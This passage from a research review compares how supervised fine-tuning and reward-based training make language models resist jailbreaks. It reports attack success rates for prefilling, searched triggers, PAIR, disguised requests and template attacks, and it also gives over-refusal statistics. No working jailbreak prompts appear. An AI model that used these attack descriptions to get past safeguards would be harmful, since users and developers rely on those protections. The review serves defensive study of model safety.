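Qi and colleagues designed demonstrations for one particular weakness, the shallow refusals that prefilling exposes. Each of their "safety recovery examples" has three parts: a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. Ordinary SFT would use only the request and the refusal. Here the model reads the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer as if it had written them, and learns to continue with the refusal. The loss is

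$$-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})$$

Half the time $k$ is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal example. Otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. For the burglary request, an example might contain the opening of a compliant answer, cut off mid-sentence and followed by "I cannot fulfill your request". The harmful tokens are in the context but don't count toward the loss, so the model does not learn to write them.

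Varying $k$ trains the model to stop at many different points. The researchers used 256 of these triplets. To keep the model helpful, they also trained it to repeat its own earlier answers $y'$ to harmless requests $x'$:

$$0.2\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + 0.8\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

The table shows attack success rates on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The names in brackets are sets of harmful requests.

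| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Searched triggers (AdvBench) | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Searched triggers (HEx-PHI) | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings (HEx-PHI) | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings (MaliciousInstruct) | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The large improvement on the prefilling tests is unsurprising because they closely resemble the training examples. But the protection also extended to searched triggers and unusual sampling settings, which get past the model's usual opening in other ways and were absent from the training data. The model's win rate against a reference model on a general helpfulness test fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

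Llama-2-7B-Chat had already gone through RLHF, so the experiment shows that a little SFT can fix a weakness that remained after RLHF, but not that SFT alone can produce a model this robust.

Recovery examples have worked less well on models with no earlier safety training. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) tried them on three base models, with stock phrases as the refusals, and measured the rate of harmful answers to direct requests. Compared with ordinary SFT on the same kind of refusal, recovery examples lowered the rate from 23.9% to 15.7% on Mistral-7B but raised it from 49.3% to 64.8% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 41.9% to 77.4% on Llama-3-8B. The researchers suggest that putting unsafe text before the refusal can lead a model to produce unsafe text. A base model also has no habit of refusing at the start of an answer, so it may need many more ordinary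 refusals before it can benefit from recovery examples.

### An apology at every position

Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, also blamed the data. When they attacked Llama-3-70B-Instruct, 441 responses contained a refusal within the first five tokens, and only 2 contained one later. Their method, decoupled refusal training, adds a second term to the recovery loss:

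$$-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{<k}) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{|h|} \log \pi_\theta(\text{“sorry”} \mid x, h_{<t})$$

The first term is essentially the one Qi and colleagues use, except that the harmful opening can be as long as the whole harmful answer. The second trains the model to produce "sorry" at every position in that answer. For a harmful answer of 200 tokens, the second term therefore trains the model to break off at 200 positions, while the first does so at only one.

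The researchers trained the base version of Llama-3-70B on 60,000 general examples and 3,000 harmful requests, each paired with a safe and a harmful answer. The ordinary SFT baseline didn't use the harmful answers, so they gave it 6,000 safety examples to compensate. People judged the responses to six attacks.

| Attack | Ordinary SFT | Recovery term only | "Sorry" term only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
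| Request hidden in a coding task | 86.0% | 88.0% | 28.0% | 21.5% |
| Iterative attacker (PAIR) | 76.0% | 78.0% | 36.0% | 24.0% |
| Human-written templates | 41.0% | 35.5% | 6.5% | 1.5% |
| Role-play with harmful examples | 51.5% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Request phrased as text to continue | 95.0% | 25.0% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| Automatically evolved templates | 74.0% | 36.0% | 12.0% | 2.0% |

The training data contained only plain requests, so the method protected against attacks it was not trained on. The recovery term helped most against the text-continuation attack, which resembles prefilling, and did not help against the coding attack. In the coding attack, the harmful request emerges only as the model completes the code, so the model has to detect the harm partway through its own answer. Training it to apologize at every position seems to teach this much better than training it on one recovery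 per example. In almost all cases, the model refused before giving any harmful steps.

The model also over-refused severely, rejecting 64.0% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, compared with 18.8% after ordinary SFT. Adding 200 such requests to the training data reduced this to 18.0%, but the average attack success rate rose from 8.8% to 13.2%. The added requests came from the same test suite as the evaluation requests, so the fix may work less well on other harmless requests.

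### Putting attacks in the training data

Another approach is to train the model on disguised requests. For *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) found about 5,700 distinct kinds of tactics that users had tried in real chat logs. Language models then rewrote harmful requests using two to seven tactics each. The dataset, WildJailbreak, has 262,000 examples of four types: direct harmful requests, disguised harmful requests, and harmless requests that resemble each of these. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers.

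The researchers trained the base version of Llama-2-7B on 300,000 general examples plus different parts of the dataset, using SFT alone. The first three columns of results show attack success rates, and the last shows how often the model wrongly refused harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks.

| Safety data | Direct requests | WildJailbreak attacks | Templates from another source | Wrongful refusals |
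|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Direct requests and harmless lookalikes | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Disguised requests and harmless lookalikes | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Both harmful types, no lookalikes | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
| All four types | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |

A model that had learned to refuse almost every direct request still answered more than half of the disguised ones. A model trained only on disguised requests also answered a fifth of the direct ones. SFT can evidently teach a model to resist disguised requests, but the training examples need to include some.

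The 1.7% figure overstates how far the protection extends, because the same system generated the training and test attacks. On templates from another source, the rate was 14.0%, still much lower than the 49.7% for a model trained on the original general dataset, which contained some refusals. The chat logs may have included similar templates, though, so this is not a clean test on unfamiliar attacks either.

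Besides preventing over-refusal, the harmless lookalikes helped the model resist attacks from the other source, which succeeded 36.7% of the time without them. This may be because a model trained only on harmful jailbreaks can fit them by refusing anything in a familiar jailbreak style, whereas the lookalikes force it to base refusals on the request itself.

Jiang and colleagues also found that some existing safety data made poor demonstrations. They trained a model on a mixture that included the preferred answers from public preference datasets, and it gave harmful answers to 66.0% of direct requests, more than a model trained without safety data. They suggest that an answer can be better than the rejected one without being good enough to imitate. This supports the claim that bad data gives SFT a worse reputation than it deserves.

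Good coverage takes far more data than Bianchi and colleagues needed for direct requests. Adding 2,000 WildJailbreak examples helped a lot, but Jiang and colleagues needed up to 60,000, along with 150,000 general examples, to score above 95% on a combined measure of refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

### Demonstrating values and reasons

Two papers from late 2026 try to make training on a small number of refusals more effective. In October, *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) proposed teaching a model to play a kind, honest and principled character. Playing this character, the language model Qwen3-Max answered about 600 questions from personality and values questionnaires, responded to everyday scenarios based on them, and refused 240 harmful requests. The target models then learned these responses through ordinary SFT, without seeing the description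 of the character.

The comparison models trained on almost exactly the same number of tokens. Their data included refusals to the same 240 requests, but written without the role, and general conversations instead of the questionnaires. The table lists the standard SFT result first, then the role-based SFT result. The attack columns show attack success rates, and the last column shows how often the model fully answered harmless requests that look suspicious.

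| Model | Unseen jailbreak templates | Prefilling | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.2% → 27.0% | 41.3% → 19.6% | 24.0% → 35.6% |
| Gemma2-2B | 3.9% → 1.5% | 65.1% → 23.3% | 24.4% → 42.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 30.1% → 13.7% | 42.6% → 16.5% | 30.0% → 54.0% |
| LRC-4B | 59.7% → 48.4% | 12.7% → 5.0% | 49.6% → 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 51.3% → 55.3% | 17.2% → 28.6% | 26.4% → 42.8% |
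| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 1.3% → 7.2% | 6.7% → 1.9% | 56.8% → 66.4% |

On the four base models, the role at least halved the success of prefilling, although neither dataset contained prefilled examples. Its effect on jailbreak templates was less consistent. On the two models that were already instruction-tuned, templates succeeded more often after role-based SFT than after standard SFT.

The proportion of refusals in the data may matter as much as the role. In another experiment, Pang and colleagues kept the 240 refusals but cut the general conversations in the standard SFT data from 258 to 107. Prefilling succeeded against Qwen2.5-3B 11.0% of the time, compared with 19.6% for role-based SFT on the full dataset, but the model fully answered just 12.4% of the harmless requests. On Llama3.1-8B, the same change barely helped, reducing the success of prefilling from 42.6% to 39.2%.

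Pang and colleagues also tested kinds of harm that they had left out of training. On one test set, they divided the success rate of prefilling attacks on these held-out kinds by the rate on the trained kinds. For Qwen2.5-3B, the ratio was 0.86 after standard SFT and 0.55 after role-based SFT. Both ratios are below 1, so the held-out kinds were easier to refuse under either method, which makes it hard to tell how much either model had generalized.

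In November, Zhang and colleagues argued that a stock refusal is easy to learn and easy to forget because it has little to do with the request. In their experiments, a model learned one fixed refusal about as quickly as an unrelated fixed sentence, within roughly 100 training steps. They replaced stock refusals with varied answers that explain why each request is harmful. To get these answers, they asked the chat version of each base model for an analysis, after weakening the refusal habits of the two chat versions that had them.

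After SFT, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 28.8% of direct requests when trained on varied explanations and 49.3% when trained on stock refusals. The figures were 10.5% and 23.9% for Mistral-7B, and 35.1% and 41.9% for Llama-3-8B. Further training on 10,000 harmless instructions undid much of the safety training. Harmful answers rose to between 59% and 70% for the models trained on explanations, and to between 75% and 87% for those trained on stock refusals.

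Length may have contributed as well as variety. For Llama-3-8B, the explanations averaged 117 words, far longer than a stock refusal, so the model had more text to learn from. The practical benefit on that model was also small. A separate judge found usable harmful details in 20.8% of answers after training on explanations, 23.5% after stock refusals and 27.5% with no safety training. These were all direct requests, so the results provide little evidence about jailbreaks.

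### Comparisons with reward-trained models

Testing the gap requires a reward-trained model from the same base, and few of these studies include one. The most useful comparison comes from Yuan and colleagues, who ran their six attacks on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Meta's chat version of the base model they used. Meta trained it with both SFT and reward-based methods. The average attack success rate was 70.6% for ordinary SFT, 34.9% for Meta's model and 8.8% for decoupled refusal training.

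SFT on ordinary demonstrations did much worse than Meta's mixed training, but SFT on better demonstrations did much better. Nearly all of that advantage came from the coding attack (which succeeded 21.5% of the time on the SFT model and 80.5% on Meta's) and the text-continuation attack (4.0% and 90.0%). PAIR succeeded 24% of the time on the SFT model and 36% on Meta's, but on only 50 requests, and the other three attacks differed by two points or less. Meta's model also scored higher on general helpfulness and was trained on different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method.

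Yuan and colleagues also gave the ordinary SFT model an extra round of DPO on the same pairs of safe and harmful answers. This made most attacks succeed less often, but not the coding attack, and decoupled refusal training did better on all six attacks. It therefore mattered that the model practised switching from a harmful answer to a refusal, not just that the data contained harmful answers. DPO does not show this switch because it presents the safe and harmful answers separately. DPO also learned from fixed text here, so the comparison does not test online reinforcement learning.

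Pang and colleagues tried RLHF on LRC-4B. Prefilling attacks succeeded 24.7% of the time before any safety training, 52.4% after RLHF and 5.0% after role-based SFT. But they used only 1% of the RLHF dataset and trained for under four minutes on four processors, so the result is almost no evidence of what RLHF can do.

One comparison favours preference optimization. Zhang and colleagues applied DPO to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a tuned version of the base model they used for SFT. After DPO, the model gave harmful answers to at most 0.2% of direct requests, compared with 10.5% for the best SFT version. However, DPO used 10,000 prompts from a safety dataset, while SFT used 1,000 harmful requests, and DPO started from a model that could already follow instructions. The difference disappeared after further training on harmless data, when the rate of harmful answers was 71% to 75% for DPO and 70% for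 the best SFT version.

Better data could also help reward-based training, as it did when Meta added adversarial prompts to Llama-2-Chat's RLHF stage. A model trained on good demonstrations might therefore beat today's reward-trained models but not one trained with rewards on equally good prompts. Jiang and colleagues list the relative merits of SFT, DPO and PPO as an open question.

### Who wrote the demonstrations

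Most of these demonstrations came from chat models that had probably learned from rewards. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was trained with RLHF, wrote the safe answers for Bianchi and colleagues and for Yuan and colleagues. One could object that SFT only passed on robustness that rewards had produced.

The results of Yuan and colleagues are evidence against this. They also ran four of their attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and it did far worse than the student model trained on its answers, so the student can't have copied its robustness from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The coding attack succeeded 85.0% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21.5% of the time on the student. PAIR succeeded 82.0% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 24.0% of the time on the student.

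A teacher model that is weak against jailbreaks can still supply useful demonstrations, because it doesn't have to answer the jailbreaks itself. For WildJailbreak, GPT-3.5 answered the plain version of each harmful request, and Jiang and colleagues paired its refusal with the disguised version to train the student to refuse that version too. Human labellers could write the refusals just as well, but tens of thousands of them would be expensive.

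The teacher may not even need safety training. Zhang and colleagues report that Mistral-7B-Instruct had none, yet the safest of their SFT models was trained on its explanations of why requests were harmful. This is evidence that imitation can work without a reward-trained teacher, at least for direct requests.

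## Whether SFT-only models fall to optimized attacks more easily than RLHF-tuned ones

A few hundred demonstrations can teach a model to refuse most direct requests, so direct requests reveal little about how SFT compares with RLHF. Triggers found by automated search are a harder test, because the search program targets one particular model, using its gradients to guess which token changes are worth trying, until it succeeds or runs out of time. Meade and colleagues (2025) found that this attack broke SFT-only models much faster than RLHF-trained ones. But two models they trained themselves did not fit this pattern, and Qi and colleagues report a far higher success rate than they did against one of the same RLHF models.

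### Triggers on thirteen open models

Meade and colleagues tested an earlier claim that a trigger found on one model usually works on others, using 13 open chat models. Six, two each from the Llama-2-Chat, Gemma and Starling families, had gone through RLHF or DPO for safety. The other seven had not: two sizes each of Vicuna and Guanaco, plus Koala, MPT-7B-Chat and OpenChat-3.5. They also fine-tuned several SFT-only models of their own to compare training methods more closely.

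They used the same 25 harmful requests to search for each trigger, ran each search for up to 24 hours, and repeated it three times. The table shows the rise in ASR after the first 100 search steps, as judged by Llama Guard. It also gives the rate of harmful answers to direct requests, which is an average over five benchmarks taken from an earlier version of the paper.

| Model | Safety training | Harmful answers, direct requests | Rise in ASR after 100 steps |
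|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | SFT, then RLHF | 0.0% | 0 points |
| Starling-7B-β | RLHF on a fine-tuned chat model | 1.0% | 0 points |
| DistilLlama2-7B | SFT on Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers | 0.2% | 40 points or more |
| Saferpaca-7B | SFT with 2,000 safety examples | 2.1% | 40 points or more |
| SelfAlign-7B | SFT on answers that a base model wrote from guidelines | 4.8% | 40 points or more |
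| Vicuna-7B | SFT on conversations with closed chat models | 12.0% | 40 points or more |

On direct requests, three of the four SFT-only models are within five points of the RLHF models. Under the search, the two groups' results diverge almost immediately. Longer searches succeeded only sometimes against the RLHF models. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, the full search produced an average rise of 4 points across three triggers. Two of the triggers had no effect, so the third must have worked on 3 of the 25 requests.

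Triggers found on SFT-only models could also be reused on new requests, so an attacker needs to run the search only once. Meade and colleagues tried the triggers on 25 further requests from the same source and on four other benchmarks, which cover topics such as hate speech and tax fraud. On all four SFT-only models whose results they highlight, the triggers worked even better on the 25 new requests than on the ones used in the search. They worked less well on a benchmark called Q-Harm, perhaps because some of its questions are harmless, such as which country the Dutch live in. Most triggers that worked on the original requests generalized however the model had been trained, but RLHF made a working trigger harder to find.

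Triggers carried over from other models showed a similar split. Those found on Vicuna and Guanaco had almost no effect on any of the six RLHF or DPO models, but some worked on Koala and MPT-7B-Chat. Even the two sizes of Llama-2-Chat resisted each other's triggers. But OpenChat resisted most transferred triggers without any preference training for safety, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was vulnerable to them despite its RLHF training. Vicuna learned from conversations with closed models like OpenAI's, which may explain why its triggers work on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

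### What the distilled model did not inherit

DistilLlama2-7B is the most informative of the SFT-only models. Meade and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-2-7B to reproduce Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers to a large set of prompts that users had shared online, to test whether it would also acquire the chat model's resistance to triggers. The trained model learned to refuse almost as reliably as Llama-2-7B-Chat, with 0.2% harmful answers against 0.0%, but it acquired almost none of the chat model's resistance to triggers.

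Both models have the same architecture and pretraining, and they refuse in much the same words, so neither the base model nor the wording of the refusals can explain the teacher's advantage. Something else in Meta's training must explain it, and RLHF is an obvious candidate.

Another difference is that Llama-2-Chat trained partly on adversarial prompts from Meta's annotators, while the student learned mostly from ordinary conversations. The student may have seen few of the disguised requests that SFT models needed in the WildJailbreak experiments. A fairer test of imitation would also train the student on the teacher's answers to Meta's adversarial prompts.

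The gap may also arise because the search program has to raise the probability of a compliant opening, which takes more work when that probability starts lower. Suppose an SFT model gives the opening a probability of one in a thousand and an RLHF model gives it one in a billion. To make the opening nearly certain, the program must raise its log-probability by about 6.9 on the SFT model and 20.7 on the RLHF model. If each step adds a similar amount, the search will take about three times as many steps on the RLHF model, and a search that can add only 10 before it stalls will succeed only on the SFT model.

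RLHF could produce such a difference by repeatedly penalizing compliant openings, without teaching the model anything more about harm. The gap would then fit the view that both methods mainly change the first few tokens. Meade and colleagues don't report the starting probabilities, so this explanation remains a guess. They also stress that effective triggers may exist for the RLHF models, even though this search rarely finds them.

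### The pair that broke equally fast

In one controlled comparison, Meade and colleagues trained two copies of Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, a small open model, on Anthropic's public preference dataset, one with SFT and the other with DPO. The DPO copy broke as fast as the SFT copy, and its average rise in ASR was about the same. If preference training itself produced the robustness, the DPO copy should have taken longer to break.

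The researchers suggest that the model was too small, or the data too limited, for DPO to work well. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result and did not repeat the comparison on a larger model. The data may well have been a problem, since Jiang and colleagues found that the preferred answers in public preference datasets can be poor demonstrations. If many of those answers are not clear refusals, neither copy had much to learn from. The comparison also covers only DPO, so it leaves open whether online RLHF, which Llama-2-Chat and Starling went through, would have helped.

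Still, this is the only pair in the study that shares a base model and a dataset, and it shows no advantage for preference training. The other comparisons are between whole training programmes. Meade and colleagues acknowledge that data and scale could matter as well as method, and that several of the RLHF and DPO models had gone through extensive human red-teaming. Saferpaca's safety training, by contrast, used 2,000 examples, none of which contained an attack. The six safety-trained models also come from only three developers, so they amount to three independent cases.

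The models also had different system messages, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Meade and colleagues gave Starling and OpenChat the long message that Meta wrote for Llama-2-Chat, which forbids harmful, unethical or illegal content. Vicuna's message only calls for helpful, detailed and polite answers. Meta's message can't explain the whole difference in robustness, because DistilLlama2, Saferpaca and SelfAlign were trained with it and were still broken quickly. But results from another benchmark suggest that it probably made Starling look more robust than it was.

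### Two results for the same model

Qi and colleagues report that triggers found by search succeeded against Llama-2-7B-Chat 65.6% of the time on AdvBench. Meade and colleagues, who drew their 25 requests from the same collection, report a low average rise in attack success for this model, with wide variation between triggers. The difference matters because Llama-2-7B-Chat is the main example of a model that RLHF made robust.

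Meade and colleagues partly resolved it in an appendix to the earlier version of their paper. They repeated the attack under conditions much closer to those its inventors had used, and the success rate rose to 50.0%. The table compares the three experiments.

| | Meade and colleagues, main test | Meade and colleagues, repeat | Qi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests used in the search | 25, from a varied subset of AdvBench | 25, chosen at random from AdvBench | 50 |
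| Length of search | Up to 24 hours | 500 steps | 500 steps |
| Result reported | Mean of 3 runs | Mean of 3 runs | Mean of the best 3 of 10 runs |
| Judge | Llama Guard | Search for refusal phrases | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Success on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Low, with wide variation | 50.0% (best run 84.6%) | 65.6% |

The searches in the main test succeeded less often even though they ran for about 1,730 steps on average, over three times as long as in the other two experiments, so the search budget cannot explain the lower success rate. The system message cannot explain it either, because Qi and colleagues also used Meta's official one during the attack.

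The choice of requests probably matters a lot. AdvBench is repetitive. The word "bomb" appears in 25 of its requests, and a trigger that works on one of those is likely to work on the others. The varied subset removes much of this repetition. In Qi and colleagues' own results, the same attack succeeded only 36.5% of the time on HEx-PHI, which covers 11 categories of harm.

Their way of choosing runs also raised the figure. The search often fails to converge on this model, so they ran it ten times and averaged the three best results. If exactly three of the ten runs converge, and each reaches 65%, the reported figure is 65%, but the average over all ten is just under 20%. A researcher who makes only three runs has a 29% chance of getting three failures and concluding that the model is unbreakable. Qi and colleagues describe their figure as a measure of the worst case. It is reasonable for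 that purpose, because an attacker who has the model's weights can repeat the search and keep the best trigger.

The judges differ in less predictable ways. Searching for refusal phrases probably inflated the 50.0%, while Qi and colleagues' strict threshold for harm is unlikely to have inflated the 65.6%. Meade and colleagues checked Llama Guard's verdicts on 256 answers by hand and found good agreement (a kappa of 0.72), but those answers came from triggers found on Vicuna. An RLHF model may fail differently, such as by refusing and then complying anyway. The benchmark paper *HarmBench* (2024) reports that Llama Guard judged only 50.8% of such answers correctly.

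Meade and colleagues stopped each answer after 64 tokens, which could hide the same kind of failure. If the model opens with a long warning before it complies, the harmful part may come after the cutoff. One Llama-2-7B-Chat refusal quoted by Qi and colleagues runs to 325 tokens. Meade and colleagues also always took the model's most probable next token, while Qi and colleagues sampled with some randomness, so a model that is close to complying may comply in some samples. Neither study measured how much these choices matter.

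The repeat experiment also tested an SFT-only model, Vicuna-7B, so it shows how the gap changes under the more generous conditions. On the requests used in the search, the mean success rate was 88.5% for Vicuna and 50.0% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. With each model's best trigger, the rates were 96.2% and 84.6%, respectively. On 100 new requests, however, those triggers succeeded 93.3% and 59.7% of the time. Llama-2-7B-Chat was still harder to break, but an attacker willing to run the search several times could break it on most of a fixed list of requests. The two papers are compatible if RLHF made attacks slower and less reliable but did not prevent them.

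### Whether the ranking holds for other attacks

Searched triggers are one kind of optimized attack. *HarmBench* reports a much broader comparison from early 2024, covering 18 attack methods and 33 models. The table shows attack success rates for seven of these models on the benchmark's standard requests. A fine-tuned classifier counted an attack as successful if the model clearly attempted to fulfill the request, even if it did so poorly.

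| Model | Training | Searched triggers | Iterative attacker (PAIR) | Evolved templates | Human-written jailbreaks | Direct requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | SFT, RLHF, red-teaming | 28.0% | 15.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Baichuan 2 13B | Red-teaming, RL with a harmlessness reward | 87.0% | 66.0% | 89.4% | 36.7% | 12.5% |
| Starling 7B | RLHF on top of OpenChat 3.5 | 89.0% | 70.4% | 96.0% | 76.3% | 65.0% |
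| OpenChat 3.5 | Fine-tuning, no safety measures | 85.5% | 63.0% | 97.0% | 64.0% | 50.5% |
| Vicuna 13B | SFT | 87.0% | 59.0% | 82.5% | 46.9% | 13.5% |
| Koala 13B | SFT, with some adversarial prompts | 83.0% | 70.5% | 86.5% | 39.8% | 29.5% |
| R2D2 (7B) | SFT plus training against triggers | 0.0% | 57.5% | 10.5% | 5.2% | 1.0% |

Llama-2-13B-Chat resists every attack better than both SFT models, Vicuna and Koala, so the ranking that Meade and colleagues found for this family also holds for role-play, persuasion and iterative rewriting. It does not hold for RLHF models in general. Baichuan 2, which went through red-teaming and reinforcement learning with a reward for harmlessness, fell to triggers found by search exactly as often as Vicuna did. It did better than Vicuna against human-written jailbreaks but worse against PAIR and evolved templates.

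Starling is a more telling case, because its developers started from OpenChat 3.5 and applied RLHF with a reward for helpfulness and harmlessness. Starling did no better than OpenChat against triggers found by search, and it gave harmful answers to more of the direct requests. The reward may have favoured helpfulness over harmlessness, and we can't tell from the label "RLHF" how the two were balanced.

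Starling's results in *HarmBench* also conflict with those of Meade and colleagues, who found that it resisted triggers well. The system message is a likely reason. Meade and colleagues used Meta's safety message with Starling and OpenChat. In their tests, the two Starling models gave harmful answers to 1.0% and 2.9% of direct requests, and OpenChat to 2.2%. In *HarmBench*, the rates were 65.0% for Starling and 50.5% for OpenChat. Vicuna-13B, whose system message doesn't mention safety, had rates of 2.8% in their tests and 13.5% in *HarmBench*. The requests and judges also differed between the studies, but this affected all the models, and the change was several times larger for Starling and OpenChat than for Vicuna. Much of Starling's apparent robustness may therefore have come from the safety message rather than from RLHF.

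Without Starling, the case for RLHF depends heavily on Llama-2-Chat, along with Gemma, which had no system message. *HarmBench* found that robustness varied little within model families but greatly between them, and that it was unrelated to size among models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers conclude that training data and methods matter far more than scale. They tested no models as small as 1.3 billion parameters, so their results can't settle whether that is too few for DPO.

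R2D2 is evidence that rewards are not necessary for resisting triggers. To build it, the researchers started from the base version of Mistral-7B and kept a pool of 180 harmful requests, each with its own trigger. During training, they kept updating the triggers to work against the current version of the model. If $x$ is a request with its trigger, $t$ a compliant opening and $r$ a fixed refusal, the loss is

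$$-\log\big(1 - \pi_\theta(t \mid x)\big) \;-\; \log \pi_\theta(r \mid x) \;+\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

The first term in R2D2's training loss lowers the probability of the compliant opening, the second is ordinary imitation of a refusal, and the third is SFT on general conversations to keep the model useful. The training uses no reward model or human comparisons. Triggers found by search succeeded against R2D2 0.0% of the time, compared with 28.0% for Llama-2-13B-Chat and 90.5% for Zephyr, which has the same base model as R2D2 and similar general training. The search also failed to make compliant openings probable on R2D2, which fits the idea that a low starting probability stops the search.

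Training R2D2 against gibberish prompts made it resist them but helped less against attacks that look different. PAIR, which writes fluent prompts, succeeded 57.5% of the time on R2D2 and 15.0% on Llama-2-13B-Chat. By contrast, training on recovery examples gave some protection against triggers even though the examples contained none.

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) later found the reverse pattern in a model trained with rewards. The researchers attacked Qwen3-4B and a version of it with additional safety RL. After ten search steps, triggers had succeeded on 67% of requests for the safety-trained version and 36% for the original. Ten rounds of PAIR succeeded less often against the safety-trained version (75%) than against the original (98%). The researchers point out that the safety RL used adversarial prompts in natural language, so it didn't cover searched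 triggers. Triggers also succeeded less often against an SFT version of the open model Tülu 3 (31%) than against the versions further trained with DPO (52%) and then RL (54%). Ten steps is a very short search, and Meade and colleagues had no success against their two RLHF models in the first hundred. But the results make it hard to argue that adding rewards reliably protects a model against triggers.

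These results fit the explanation that models best resist attacks like those in their training. Llama-2-Chat, which went through a long programme of human red-teaming, is strongest against attacks written in ordinary language, while R2D2 was trained on triggers and resists those best. The training method seems to matter less than which attacks the developers included. This doesn't explain why Llama-2-Chat also resists triggers better than most SFT models, since Meta's red-teamers wrote their prompts by hand.

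### Expert attacks on deployed systems

Attackers who tailor their methods to a particular target have since broken RLHF-tuned models too. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a study in which such adaptive attacks beat 12 recent defences more than 90% of the time. Developers of the leading chat systems now combine SFT with reward-based training and add further safeguards around the model, so tests of these systems show how well the whole combination works but provide little evidence about either training method.

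The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of tests of leading systems, beginning in November 2023. According to the UK government's announcement of the findings, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the institute's experts found ways around the safeguards of every system they tested. But the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose about 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, reports that the time for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months.

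Davies reports that scores on capability benchmarks accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks, and attributes improved resistance to the work that companies put into safeguards. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak robustness, similarly attributes newer models' robustness to better data, several stages of safety training and more red-teaming. It also tests whether newer models might do better because they trained on the test questions. When two older models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, were fine-tuned on HarmBench, their average ASR fell by 27.9% on HarmBench and by 26.1% on a new dataset, but they remained well behind the newest models. The comparison doesn't show whether SFT or rewards contributed more to the newer models' lead.

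Some of the improvement comes from classifiers, separate models that screen requests or answers and block harmful ones. They make it hard for outsiders to judge how well a model itself refuses. This problem affected *HarmBench* in 2024, when Anthropic and Google offered Claude and Gemini only through interfaces with filters that users could not remove. PAIR succeeded on 2.0% of standard requests against Claude 2 and 38.5% against GPT-4. Both models had extensive safety training, and the researchers believed that GPT-4's interface had no filter. Claude 2's lower rate could be due to better refusals, the filter, or both.

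Davies's figures suggest that such outer safeguards now matter a lot. Jailbreaking a system for help with biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Developers normally train one model to refuse both, so extra protection for biology is a likely reason for the 30-fold difference, though more refusal training on biology could also contribute. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed systems. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the developer's classifiers, which could help explain the gap, but closed systems may also have better-trained models. Testers could measure the classifiers' effect directly by running the same attacks with the classifiers on and off, but they would need the developer's cooperation.

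These measurements date from late 2025. Companies have released stronger models since, and attacks have also advanced. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

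## Whether the training method matters when model and data are held fixed

Finished models such as Llama-2-Chat and Vicuna differ in much more than their training method, and data alone can have a large effect. In the WildJailbreak experiments, SFT models became far harder to break when Jiang and colleagues added disguised requests to the training data. A difference in how easily two finished models break, however large, is therefore evidence for one training method over another only if both models learned from similar data.

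A fair test would be to train copies of one base model on the same data and change only the method. Researchers can only approximate this, because even when the requests are identical, preference optimization uses bad answers and online reinforcement learning uses rewards, both of which contain information that is missing from SFT. Meade and colleagues came fairly close with two 1.3-billion-parameter models and found that DPO gave no advantage over SFT. Other researchers have since run similar tests on larger models.

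### SFT and ORPO on three base models

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways. For ordinary SFT, they used 16,000 harmless examples from the instruction dataset Alpaca and 4,000 examples from the safety dataset BeaverTails. For SFT with reasoning, they added explanations, written by GPT-4o, of why each request was safe or harmful. The third method was ORPO, which adds a comparison to the SFT loss:

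$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_w) - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the good answer, $y_l$ is the bad one, and an answer with probability $p$ has odds of $p/(1-p)$. The first term trains the model to imitate the good answer, and the second trains it to raise that answer's odds relative to those of the bad one, with $\lambda$ setting the weight of the second term. ORPO uses no reward model and samples no answers from the model during training, so comparing it with SFT tests whether training against bad answers helps, but not whether reward scores or newly sampled answers do. The researchers deliberately left out online reinforcement learning because it generates new data during training, so the methods would no longer have been trained on the same data.

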